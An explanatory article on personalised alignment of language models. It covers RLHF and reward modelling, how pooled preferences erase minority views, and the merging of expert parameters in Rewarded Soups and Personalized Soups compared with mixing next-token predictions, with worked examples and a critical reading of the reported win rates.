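# Adapting one language model to many users by merging parameters and steering decoding

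## Why one model trained on average preferences does not suit every user

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. Developers usually train the model on a large amount of text, then adjust it so that its answers match what people prefer. The standard adjustment fits the model to the pooled choices of many raters. But users disagree about what makes a good answer. For example, one may want two sentences while another wants the background and the exceptions. Personalised alignment means fitting a model's answers to a particular user's preferences rather than an average rater's. Several methods try to do this from one shared model, called the base model, without training a new model for each person. Some average the parameters (the numbers inside the network) of models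 trained on different preferences. Others change the next-token probabilities while the model writes.

### From pairwise choices to a trained model

The standard adjustment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. All later training started from the resulting model, so it serves as the base model here.

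The contractors then compared answers. For each prompt they ranked between four and nine of them, and every ranking breaks down into pairs, 36 pairs for nine answers. OpenAI used the pairs to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). The link between that number and the choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

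The probability that a rater prefers one response over another depends only on how much higher its reward is. A gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model's parameters towards higher scores. It does so under a restraint. Writing π for the model in training and π₀ for the base model, the aim is to maximise

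average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's output distribution has moved from the old one, and β, the KL penalty weight, sets the price of moving. The penalty has a practical purpose. A reward model is accurate only for text like the text it was fitted on, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out, and without a penalty the language model can drift into odd text that scores well, or collapse into a few high-scoring answers.

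*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that clips its objective, which removes the incentive to change the model a lot in a single update. Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, aims at the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, but uses neither and instead trains the language model with a loss on the preference pairs.

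Researchers usually report the outcome as a win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons in which a judge prefers one method's answer to another's. OpenAI's labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of equal size in 85% of comparisons. Human judges are slow and cost money, so many papers use a model judge, a language model that picks the better answer. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to decide which of two answers better fitted a stated preference, and 24 crowdworkers to check the results. It left ties out of the win rate, which can change the figure considerably. A method with 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties scores 57% if ties are left out, 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and 40% if ties don't count as wins.

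### What pooling does to disagreement

The reward model's input does not identify the person who made a choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for such information, which affects the choices but is unavailable to the reward model.

Suppose that 60% of users want short answers and 40% want detailed ones, that they all choose accordingly, and that the prompts don't reveal which kind of user is asking. Short answers then win 60% of the comparisons in the pooled data. The Bradley–Terry formula fits this with a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, in favour of the short answer for every user. If the base model writes short and detailed answers equally often, training with β = 1 produces a model that gives every user short answers 60% of the time, whichever kind they want. With β = 0.1 the figure rises to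 98%, so the 40% of users who want detail hardly ever get it.

With more than two candidate answers, the majority can lose too. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward fitted to pooled choices ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers short, medium, detailed, while 40% rank them medium, detailed, short. The short answer wins 60% of its comparisons with the other two. The medium answer wins 40% of its comparisons with the short one and all of its comparisons with the detailed one. Its average is therefore 70%, and it receives the highest reward even though most raters put the short answer first. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a preference for breadth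 of acceptability over depth of support, which can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists both dissatisfied majorities and erased minorities among the effects to expect. The theorem makes the idealised assumptions that comparisons are unlimited and that the reward model can give each answer any score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, under such idealised assumptions, DPO also ranks answers by Borda count.

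A comparison also records which answer a rater preferred, but not how much the choice mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives poorer students of information they need to work out whether they can afford college.

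Labellers for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. If every comparison were equally contested, that rate would correspond to a split of roughly 84 to 16, so the 60–40 case is more divided than the typical comparison in that data. Some of the disagreement is also error rather than a difference in preference, and no method can personalise to error. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where labellers compared summaries, taking the most common label from three people raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, and researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time.

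Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for labellers inside it. So an averaged preference carries over fairly well to new people, at least to those hired for the same job through the same vendors. But preferring short answers to long ones is a matter of taste rather than an error, and discussion would not remove that preference.

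Current practice may also hide more disagreement than the theory implies. A perfectly fitted reward model would give contested pairs a small gap, like the 0.41 above. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that the reward models it tested predicted similar gaps for disputed pairs and pairs where raters agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. Developers often take a majority vote before fitting, which would turn the 60–40 split into a unanimous one.

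### A reward vector and a set of weights

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that no system can fit everyone's preferences at once, and they proposed models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups. To do this for individuals, one needs a description of what varies between them. The common approach splits the single reward into several reward dimensions, each scoring one quality of an answer, such as conciseness or humour. An answer then has a reward vector r = (r₁, …, rₙ), and a user has preference weights w = (w₁, …, wₙ), which are numbers that say how much each dimension matters to that user. In the usual convention the weights are at least zero and add up to 1. The user's own reward is the weighted sum

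w·r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) and *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) both build on this sum. Jang and colleagues use a cruder version, in which a user makes three choices: elementary or expert, concise or informative, and friendly or unfriendly. This gives eight kinds of user.

With w·r in place of the pooled reward, the best possible model for a user has a known form. For a given prompt,

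π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(w·r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is short. Substituting π* into the KL-penalised objective turns it into β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the maximum lies exactly at π = π*. In words, the ideal model for a user takes the base model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with that user's reward. A small β makes the factor steep. (Halpern and colleagues define β the other way up, as a multiplier on the reward, so in their formulas a large β means a weak restraint.)

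In this example with invented numbers, three candidate answers to one question are scored for conciseness and detail. The short answer scores (1, 0), the medium one (0.6, 0.6) and the detailed one (0, 1). The wordy base model produces them with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. Ana's weights for the two qualities are (0.9, 0.1), Ben's are (0.1, 0.9), and β is 0.25. For Ana, the short answer has a weighted score of 0.9, so its factor is exp(0.9/0.25) = 36.6, and multiplying by the base probability of 0.2 gives 7.32. The same steps give 3.31 for the medium answer and 0.75 for the detailed one. Dividing each result by their total, Z = 11.37, gives Ana's column in the table. The last column shows the optimum for the users' average weights, (0.5, 0.5).

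| Answer | Base model | Optimum for Ana | Optimum for Ben | Optimum for averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 64% | 1% | 17% |
| Medium | 30% | 29% | 15% | 39% |
| Detailed | 50% | 7% | 84% | 44% |

Ana's average reward, measured by her own weights, is 0.76 from her own optimum and 0.43 from the optimum for the average preferences, hardly more than the 0.41 she gets from the base model. Ben gets 0.84 from his own optimum, 0.64 from the averaged one and 0.65 from the base model, so in this example training on the average leaves him very slightly worse off than no training.

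### The price of reaching each user's target

The optimum is easy to calculate for three answers, but for a real model Z is a sum over every text the model could write, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation. Best-of-N is a rough workaround that samples N answers from the base model, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring. It changes no parameters, but each reply requires N generations, and it can return only what the base model happens to produce. With the wordy model above, a pool of four answers has a 59% chance of containing the short one that Ana wants. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) also chooses from a fixed pool, but finds the answer by asking the user to compare a few pairs.

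The direct alternative is to run the training procedure once for each set of weights. Rame and colleagues reject this as unscalable because small changes in preference can call for quite different models, so the grid of weights must be fine. In steps of 0.1, three reward dimensions already allow 66 different weightings, and five allow 1,001. For the largest InstructGPT, the PPO run took 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. That is modest for one model, but 61 such runs would use as much computation as training GPT-3. Data is also scarce. OpenAI's reward model drew on rankings for 33,000 prompts, far more than any one person will supply, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that training on a single user's small record risks overfitting to it.

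Adapters greatly reduce the storage needed for many adapted models. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it: W = W₀ + BA. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 update to it needs about 98,000. The method cut the file for an adapted GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so 100 adapted models sharing one base model take up about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Training an adapter also takes somewhat fewer computing resources than training the full model. But each adapter still needs its own preference data and training run, and a server that has folded one user's adapter into the weights cannot easily process another user's request in the same batch.

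The alternative is to approximate each user's optimum from parts that all users share. Rewarded Soups and Personalized Soups train a separate expert, either a copy of the base model or an adapter for it, on each reward dimension or preference, then average the experts' parameters. Value Augmented Sampling (VAS) and PAD guide the choice of each token during decoding. VAS uses a value function, which estimates the reward that the finished answer will receive, and PAD uses a reward model that takes the preference as input.

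Papers often describe such methods as "training-free" or as working "without retraining", but the methods differ considerably in how much training and compute they need. Chen and colleagues call PAD training-free because the base model stays as it is, yet they train a reward model for it in two stages, one for general features of text and one for the differences between preferences. Rame and colleagues' method needs a full reinforcement learning run for every reward dimension before it can serve any user. All users share this training, so the compute per user falls as their number grows. Training a separate adapter for each person, by contrast, takes more compute with every new user. Finding out what a person wants also takes work for each user, but for a merged model it can be done without training, by trying several mixtures on sample prompts and keeping the one that scores best by that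 user's reward. Preference prompting, which states the preference in the prompt, needs neither shared nor per-user training. A merged model generates text with the same compute as a single model, while guided decoding has to run the scoring model alongside the base model for every answer.

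## Averaging the parameters of separately trained models

The simplest way to build a user's model from shared parts is to average their parameters. It is a little surprising that this works, because a language model is a long chain of non-linear operations. If two networks learn the same task separately from scratch, the average of their parameters usually performs far worse than either network. The average becomes useful when both networks started as copies of the same trained model. In 2023, Rame and colleagues used this fact to trade off one reward against another in a method called Rewarded Soups. Jang and colleagues then tried merging on preferences that a user might state, such as wanting a short, friendly answer that a child could follow.

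### Rewarded Soups

The method begins with a model that already follows instructions. From copies of it, Rame and colleagues train one expert per reward, using reinforcement learning on that reward alone. Writing θᵢ for the full list of parameters of expert i, the merged model has the parameters

θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₙθₙ

where the merge coefficients λ are at least zero and add up to 1. Every number in the merged model is the weighted average of the numbers in the same position in the experts. Changing λ takes some arithmetic and no training, so n training runs give a continuous range of models.

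When the experts are adapters, they all share the frozen weights W₀, and the average becomes

W(λ) = W₀ + λ₁B₁A₁ + … + λₙBₙAₙ

This formula averages the products BᵢAᵢ. Averaging the Bᵢ and Aᵢ matrices separately and then multiplying the averages gives a different result, because the product includes terms such as B₁A₂, which combine matrices from different adapters that were not trained together.

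Rame and colleagues rest the method on two working hypotheses, so called because they checked them by experiment and could prove them only in simplified cases. The first is linear mode connectivity. For every reward Rₖ and every choice of λ, it requires

Rₖ(θ(λ)) ≥ λ₁Rₖ(θ₁) + … + λₙRₖ(θₙ)

In words, the merged model must score at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the experts' scores. Suppose a conciseness expert scores 0.8 for conciseness and 0.2 for detail, and a detail expert scores the reverse. A half-and-half merge must then score at least 0.5 on both. On a graph with one reward on each axis, the merged models must lie on or above the straight line between the two experts. (Earlier work used the term for the accuracy or loss of a single task.)

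The second hypothesis is that the merged models cover all Pareto-optimal trade-offs between the rewards. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model attainable with the same training procedure scores higher on one reward without scoring lower on another. The definition is limited to the same procedure because better data or a better algorithm could always raise the scores. This hypothesis is stronger than linear mode connectivity. In the example, a merge that scores 0.5 on both rewards satisfies linear mode connectivity, but it is not Pareto-optimal if training directly on the sum of the rewards could reach 0.7 on both. If the second hypothesis holds and a user's reward is a weighted sum w·r, then some λ gives the best attainable model for that user.

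### Why the experts need a common starting point

The hidden units of a neural network have no fixed order. Two networks trained from scratch can therefore compute much the same thing with their units in different orders, and averaging them combines parameters that have unrelated functions. Researchers have tried reordering the units before averaging, with what Rame and colleagues call moderate results. Fine-tuned copies of one trained model avoid the problem because their units start out aligned and fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly.

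A short calculation shows why a small distance helps. Let f(x, θ) be the network's output for input x, and merge two experts as θ(λ) = (1−λ)θ₁ + λθ₂. Expert 1 differs from the merged model by λ(θ₁−θ₂), and expert 2 differs from it by −(1−λ)(θ₁−θ₂). If the experts are close together, the output changes almost in proportion to the parameters, with slope ∇f:

f(x, θ₁) ≈ f(x, θ(λ)) + λ∇f·(θ₁−θ₂)

f(x, θ₂) ≈ f(x, θ(λ)) − (1−λ)∇f·(θ₁−θ₂)

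If we multiply the first line by 1−λ and the second by λ, then add them, the slope terms cancel. The merged model's output is therefore approximately the weighted average of the experts' outputs, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between the experts' parameters. So merging approximates prediction mixing, which runs every expert and combines their next-token probabilities, but uses less compute. In an image-captioning experiment, Rame and colleagues found that averaging two experts' predictions scored better than averaging their parameters but took twice as much compute during generation.

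The calculation also suggests that long training could harm merging, since it gives the experts more time to drift apart. But when Rame and colleagues doubled the length of training for news summaries and for captions, merging still worked well throughout.

The merge coefficients need not equal the user's preference weights. Suppose each reward falls off with the squared distance from its own expert, Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ‖θ−θᵢ‖², where ηᵢ is the steepness of the fall. Setting the slope of the weighted sum to zero gives the best coefficients:

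λᵢ = wᵢηᵢ / (w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ)

Ana, from the earlier example, gives conciseness a weight of 0.9 and detail a weight of 0.1. If the detail reward falls off nine times as steeply as the conciseness reward, both products of weight and steepness equal 0.9, and her best merge is an equal mix of the two experts despite her strong preference for short answers. This formula assumes that each reward is equally steep in every direction. Without that assumption, one coefficient per expert may not suit every parameter, and even the best merge can miss the optimum. In the captioning experiment, setting λ to w came close to the best result.

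### How merging did on language tasks

For the language experiments, Rame and colleagues started with a version of LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to follow instructions, and trained adapters on it with PPO. The clearest tests were on summaries of Reuters news articles and Reddit posts. One reward model scored how complete a summary was, and another scored how factual it was.

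For comparison, they also trained models directly on weighted sums of the two rewards, with a separate run for each weighting, which is the standard form of multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). They then measured the area between an ideal point and the trade-off curve of each set of models, where a smaller area is better. On news, the area was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for MORL, about 8% worse for merging. On Reddit posts, merging was slightly better, at 1.176 against 1.186. In both cases the merged models scored above the straight line between the experts, as linear mode connectivity requires. Merging therefore came close to MORL's results with only two training runs.

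Summaries of one article, about vigilante killings in Malawi, show the effect of moving λ. The completeness expert's summary covered rumours of vampires, the killings and the response of the United Nations and the US embassy, but hit the length limit mid-sentence. The factuality expert's summary was nine words about violence, panic and death. The summaries from the merged models mostly became shorter as λ moved towards factuality, but their content changed abruptly. For example, a death toll of nine appeared at λ = 0.2 and was gone at 0.5. In this example, the factuality expert seems to make fewer mistakes partly because its summary contains fewer claims.

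These experiments don't closely resemble personalised alignment. The answers were only 16 to 32 tokens long, and reward models scored them. For the other tasks (Stack Exchange answers, film reviews and replies from an assistant), the reward models all measured whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in their architecture and training. An average of four assistant experts offered a reasonable compromise between four such reward models, but trading off four estimates of the same quality is easier than serving people who want different things.

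Rame and colleagues also found that merging did best, relative to direct training, when the rewards were similar. In captioning, direct training did better when one of the two rewards was METEOR, which measures overlap with human captions. Optimising for METEOR lowered the other scores. In image generation, results got worse when they included a reward that conflicted with image quality. They expect less favourable results for fully opposed rewards, because training on them pulls the experts further apart. This is a serious limit for personalisation, where a user may want something between two opposites.

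### Training the six experts of Personalized Soups

Jang and colleagues extended the idea to longer answers and to preferences written in plain language. Their base model was Tulu-7B, an instruction-following version of LLaMA-7B. They defined six preferences in three opposed pairs:

| Quality | First preference | Opposed preference |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school pupil can follow the answer | Only a PhD student in the field could follow it |
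| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with all the background |
| Style | Friendly, witty and humorous | Unfriendly |

Each simulated user holds one preference from each pair, which gives the eight kinds of user mentioned earlier. The preferences don't vary in strength, so a user can't care a lot about conciseness and only a little about style.

The training data came from 10,000 prompts in GPT4-Alpaca, a public instruction dataset already used in training Tulu. For each preference, a larger model, Tulu-30B, wrote two answers with the preference stated in its prompt. GPT-4 then chose the answer that fitted the preference better, so the main training used no preference data from humans.

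Comparing only pairs of answers that both aimed at the preference had produced reward models that held up less well in PPO training. Jang and colleagues therefore added a neutral answer and a negative one to each prompt and trained the reward model on four comparisons:

1. the better positive answer over the other positive answer, as chosen by GPT-4;
2. a positive answer over the neutral one;
3. a positive answer over the negative one;
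4. the neutral answer over the negative one.

The last three need no judge, because how the answers were produced determines their order. They also train the reward model on both large and small differences in how well an answer fits. A conciseness model trained only on pairs of short answers, for example, would have little basis for scoring a long one.

Jang and colleagues then used PPO to train an adapter on Tulu-7B for each preference, with one pass over the 10,000 prompts. To serve a user who wants elementary, concise and friendly answers, the method merges the three matching adapters, using coefficients that add up to 1. Jang and colleagues do not give the values they used, but a third each would be the natural choice, since the method does not represent how strongly the user holds each preference.

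Each merged model contains one expert from each pair, so the method never averages the concise expert with the informative one. The conflicts that Jang and colleagues describe are between different users' preferences, while the experts within any single merge are mostly compatible. The experiment therefore does not test the case that Rame and colleagues warned about, and it does not cover a user who wants answers of medium length.

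Jang and colleagues also do not say whether a merged model still receives the preference sentences in its input when it answers a user; they describe only the merging at that stage. If the sentences stay in the prompt, some of the benefit may come from them rather than from the averaged parameters, and the comparison with the unprompted base model would measure both effects together.

### Prompted-MORL and the scaling count

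The paper's main competing method is Prompted-MORL, which trains a single model for all users. During training, a simulated user's three preference sentences follow the prompt. The model writes an answer, and one reward model scores it three times, once for each sentence. PPO then trains the model on the average of the three scores. Training alternates among the eight combinations of preferences, so the model learns to respond to whichever sentences it receives. At inference, the user's sentences follow the prompt in the same way.

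Prompted-MORL uses one set of parameters and takes the preference as text input, unlike the MORL of Rame and colleagues, which trains a separate model for each weighting.

Jang and colleagues claim that Personalized Soups scales linearly with the number of preferences while Prompted-MORL scales exponentially. With n pairs of opposed preferences there are 2n experts to train, but 2ⁿ combinations that a user could hold:

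| Pairs of preferences | Experts to train | Combinations to cover |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 |

If every combination needed as much training as one expert, Prompted-MORL would need 8 units of training with three pairs, against 6 for the separate experts, and 1,024 against 20 with ten pairs. This count overstates the difference, because Prompted-MORL takes one training run in which the combinations share the same parameters. A model that has learnt to be concise for one user may well be concise for another without practising each combination separately, much as language models follow instructions they have not seen together before. Jang and colleagues did not train Prompted-MORL on some combinations and test it on the rest, so the exponential training requirement is an upper bound that assumes the model has to see them all.

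The stronger practical argument for Personalized Soups is that adding a preference requires training only one new expert, with no changes to the existing ones, whereas Prompted-MORL requires another round of training for the shared model.

The count also doesn't measure quality. With equal coefficients, a merge of three experts includes a third of each expert's update, and a merge of ten would include a tenth. The experiments never merged more than three experts, so it is unknown whether a user would still notice any of the ten preferences.

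### What the judges preferred

For the evaluation, Jang and colleagues selected 50 prompts from the Koala test set and removed any wording that already asked for a certain level or style. The prompts include requests to explain the disease sarcoidosis and to plan a five-day trip to Switzerland. GPT-4 compared each pair of methods on all 50 prompts under eight combinations of preferences, making 400 comparisons per pair. The 24 crowdworkers judged 30 prompts per combination, or 240 in total.

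A judge compared two answers separately on each of the three preferences: expertise, informativeness and style. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. The sign of the total decided the comparison, so an answer that won on all three preferences counted the same as one that won on a single preference and tied on the others. The win rate excluded ties, and a crowdworker's verdict of "both are bad" counted as a tie.

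The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five. Multitask training taught Tulu-7B to imitate the answers that GPT-4 had selected, with the preference stated in the prompt. The last column gives averages recalculated from the wins and losses in the paper's appendix.

| Method | GPT-4 judge | Human judges, as reported | Human judges, from the appendix counts |
|---|---|---|---|
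| Personalized Soups | 55.23% | 55.29% | 54.2% |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.49% | 58.70% | 57.2% |
| Multitask training | 52.99% | 52.20% | 57.5% |
| Preference prompting | 51.68% | 44.74% | 47.4% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.57% | 46.71% | 42.6% |
| Base model, no preference stated | 44.04% | 42.36% | 41.1% |

Personalized Soups ranked first when GPT-4 was the judge, but below Prompted-MORL when crowdworkers were. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 chose Personalized Soups over Prompted-MORL 174 times to 154 (53%), while crowdworkers chose Prompted-MORL 86 times to 67 (56%).

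Either lead could be due to chance. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would be about 48% to 58% for GPT-4's judgements and about 48% to 64% for the human ones, so both include an even split. The true intervals are probably wider, because the same 50 prompts recur in all eight combinations. GPT-4 and the crowdworkers also agreed more than the totals suggest. They favoured the same method in six of the eight combinations and disagreed on the two that call for expert, concise answers. When those answers also had to be unfriendly, GPT-4 favoured Personalized Soups by 25 to 10, while the crowdworkers narrowly favoured Prompted-MORL by 10 to 7.

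Where GPT-4 and people differ, the human result deserves more weight, because GPT-4 supplied the labels for the reward models and then judged answers from models trained on those rewards. A method that learned what GPT-4 labels "concise" or "witty" would do well with GPT-4 as the judge even if human readers disagreed with those labels. But Prompted-MORL also learned from GPT-4's labels, so this alone can't explain why the order changed.

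For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the human win rates in the main results do not match the wins and losses in the appendix. The figures agree for Personalized Soups against Prompted-MORL, but the win rate of Personalized Soups against preference prompting is 62.5% in the main results and 55.1% according to the appendix counts. With the appendix figures, multitask training moves to the top of the human ranking, just ahead of Prompted-MORL, and Personalized Soups drops to third. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, which weakens Jang and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning has an advantage over imitation. GPT-4's averages also support that conclusion only in part, since multitask training scored slightly above Prompted-MORL there.

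Even with these caveats, Personalized Soups fits stated preferences better than a base model that isn't given them. It won about 60% of those comparisons when GPT-4 judged and 61% when humans did, both clearly above chance. But that base model is a weak baseline. Preference prompting, which needs no training, is a stronger one, and Personalized Soups beat it by only 55% to 45% when GPT-4 judged.

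The choice of checkpoints may also have inflated the trained models' scores. Jang and colleagues kept the checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training) with the highest average reward on the same 50 prompts they used for evaluation. Preference prompting involved no such selection, and Personalized Soups, with six experts to select, had more opportunities to benefit from it than Prompted-MORL, with one model. Using separate prompts to choose checkpoints would have avoided this problem, which matters more than usual when the margins are three to five points.

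### Two new preferences, and the effect on general quality

To test how the methods handle added styles, Jang and colleagues introduced two more, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations from eight to 16. They trained two new experts for Personalized Soups and retrained Prompted-MORL on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 preferred Personalized Soups in 59.06% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, up from 53.04% with the original eight combinations.

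The larger margin fits the idea that a shared model performs worse as the list of preferences grows, but it might also reflect limited training. If one pass over the 10,000 prompts was split among all the combinations, each would have received about 1,250 prompts with eight combinations and 625 with 16. More training might then have eliminated the margin, though it would have required more compute. The 59% is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because crowdworkers did not judge this experiment and they had reversed GPT-4's ranking on the original combinations.

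The merged models' sample answers were uneven. When asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, the model meant to be concise and sarcastic used 54 words, while the one meant to be informative and sarcastic used 23. Another answer, meant to be elementary, informative and sassy, included the invented claim that the ancient Greeks and Romans attached love letters to bananas. The aggregated win rate does not penalise such inventions, because the judge assesses answers only on the three stated preferences.

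Jang and colleagues checked general quality in a separate comparison, where GPT-4 picked the better answer overall, with no preference stated. Ordinary RLHF came first, as one would expect, because GPT-4's overall choices had also supplied the labels for RLHF training. Personalized Soups, Prompted-MORL and multitask training stayed near the level of the base model, and preference prompting fell well below it. Compared with preference prompting, merging fitted the preferences somewhat better, as judged by GPT-4, and lost much less general quality.

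It is uncertain how far that advantage extends to current systems, because all these results date from 2023 and come from one model with 7 billion parameters. Prompting works only as well as the model follows the prompt, and an instruction such as "concise, expert and unfriendly" is hard for a model like Tulu-7B to follow. Stronger models follow such combinations more reliably, which would reduce the advantage of merging.

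### Declared preferences and fixed coefficients

The researchers invented the preferences in the study, including one for unfriendly answers, which few people would request. The crowdworkers, like GPT-4, received a description of a preference and chose the answer that matched it, rather than the one they personally wanted. The study therefore measures whether a merged model follows a declared profile. It does not test whether a real person would prefer the result, or address how to estimate that person's preferences from their choices.

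The two papers also don't show that a reader notices the difference between a model with 70% of the concise expert and one with 40%, which is what preference weights are supposed to control. Rame and colleagues varied the merge coefficients smoothly, but measured the results with reward models on very short texts. Jang and colleagues had people judge full answers, but each preference was either on or off.

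Another objection is that the coefficients stay the same for every prompt and every word of the answer. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2024), who reused the base model, six preferences and 50 prompts from Personalized Soups, argue in *Orchestrating LLMs with Different Personalizations* that fixed coefficients can dilute a quality that matters only in some places. Their example is a user who wants a humorous, harmless and non-technical poem about tulips. The humour expert could write it alone, since tulips call for little caution or jargon, but the average gives the other two experts as much influence as they would have on a question about explosives. Merging also requires experts with identical architectures and access to their parameters, so it cannot combine models that companies offer only through an interface.

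## When averaged parameters miss the target, and mixing predictions instead

Merging can only produce models whose parameters are weighted averages of the experts' parameters. The simplest way to choose among these models is to use the user's preference weights as the merge coefficients, λ = w. But a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, because each layer acts on the output of the layer before it, which multiplies parameters from different layers together. In a simple two-layer network, for example, halving every weight divides the output by four. The best coefficients can therefore differ from w, and sometimes no coefficients give the right model. Prediction mixing avoids this problem by combining the experts' next-token probabilities instead of their parameters, but it takes more compute than merging.

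### A target that no merge can reach

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that merging cannot always reach a user's optimum, even when each expert is exactly optimal for its own reward. For the KL-penalised objective of RLHF, and for each of many alternatives to the KL penalty, they show that there is at least one network, with some set of rewards r and weights w, for which no average of the experts' parameters is optimal for w·r.

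Their counterexample for the KL penalty has three answers. The base model gives each a probability of 1/3, β is 1, and each of three rewards is 1 for a different answer and 0 for the other two. The network has two layers. The first turns a constant input into three hidden values, and the second turns those into three logits, the scores that a network exponentiates and normalises to get probabilities. Expert 1 sets the first hidden value to 1, connects it to the first answer with strength 1, and leaves everything else at 0. Its logits are (1, 0, 0), which give the optimal probabilities for the first reward. Experts 2 and 3 do the same with the second and third hidden values and answers.

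In a merged model, λ₁ appears once in the first layer and once in the second, so the first answer's logit is λ₁². The merged logits are therefore (λ₁², λ₂², λ₃²). A user with weights (0, 1/3, 2/3) needs the logits (t, t + 1/3, t + 2/3), where t is free because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Since the coefficients are at least zero and add up to 1, a match requires

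√t + √(t + 1/3) + √(t + 2/3) = 1

The left side is already 1.39 at t = 0 and only grows from there, so no merge reaches the target.

Merging doesn't miss by much, though. The optimal probabilities are 23%, 32% and 45%, while merging with λ = w gives 27%, 30% and 42%. That achieves about 87% of the possible improvement over the base model in the KL-penalised objective. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for merging but doesn't show that merging does badly on real language models. The result also depends on where the experts differ. If they differed only in the second layer, the merged logits would be weighted averages of the experts' logits, and λ = w would be exactly right.

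Shi and colleagues also showed that merging depends on the experts' parameters, using two T5-large models trained to give relevant and factual answers. Merging the two models and mixing their predictions initially worked about equally well. The researchers then reversed the signs of the query and key matrices in the last two layers of one expert. An attention layer multiplies these matrices together, so reversing both leaves its output unchanged. The altered expert behaved as before, but merging now gave noticeably worse results than prediction mixing, because parameters with opposite signs partly cancelled. Fine-tuning from a common starting point is unlikely to flip signs like this, so the experiment illustrates the problem but isn't a typical case.

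### Multiplying the experts' probabilities

Prediction mixing follows from the formula for a user's best model, which multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by exp(w·r/β). Suppose that each expert is optimal for its own reward, with the same base model and the same β:

πᵢ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(rᵢ(y)/β) / Zᵢ

Raise each expert's probability to the power wᵢ and multiply the results. The base model's probability then appears with the exponent w₁ + … + wₙ, which is 1, and the rewards add up in the exponent:

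π₁(y)^w₁ · … · πₙ(y)^wₙ = π₀(y) · exp(w·r(y)/β) / (Z₁^w₁ · … · Zₙ^wₙ)

The denominator is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives exactly the user's optimum π*. The method needs no reward model at this stage because the experts' probabilities already contain the rewards, up to a constant.

The earlier example, where Ana's weights are 0.9 for conciseness and 0.1 for detail, shows this. The first two columns below show the optimal expert for each quality, with β = 0.25 as before.

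| Answer | Conciseness expert | Detail expert | Weighted product, rescaled | Ordinary weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 74.1% | 0.6% | 64% | 67% |
| Medium | 22.5% | 10.7% | 29% | 21% |
| Detailed | 3.4% | 88.6% | 7% | 12% |

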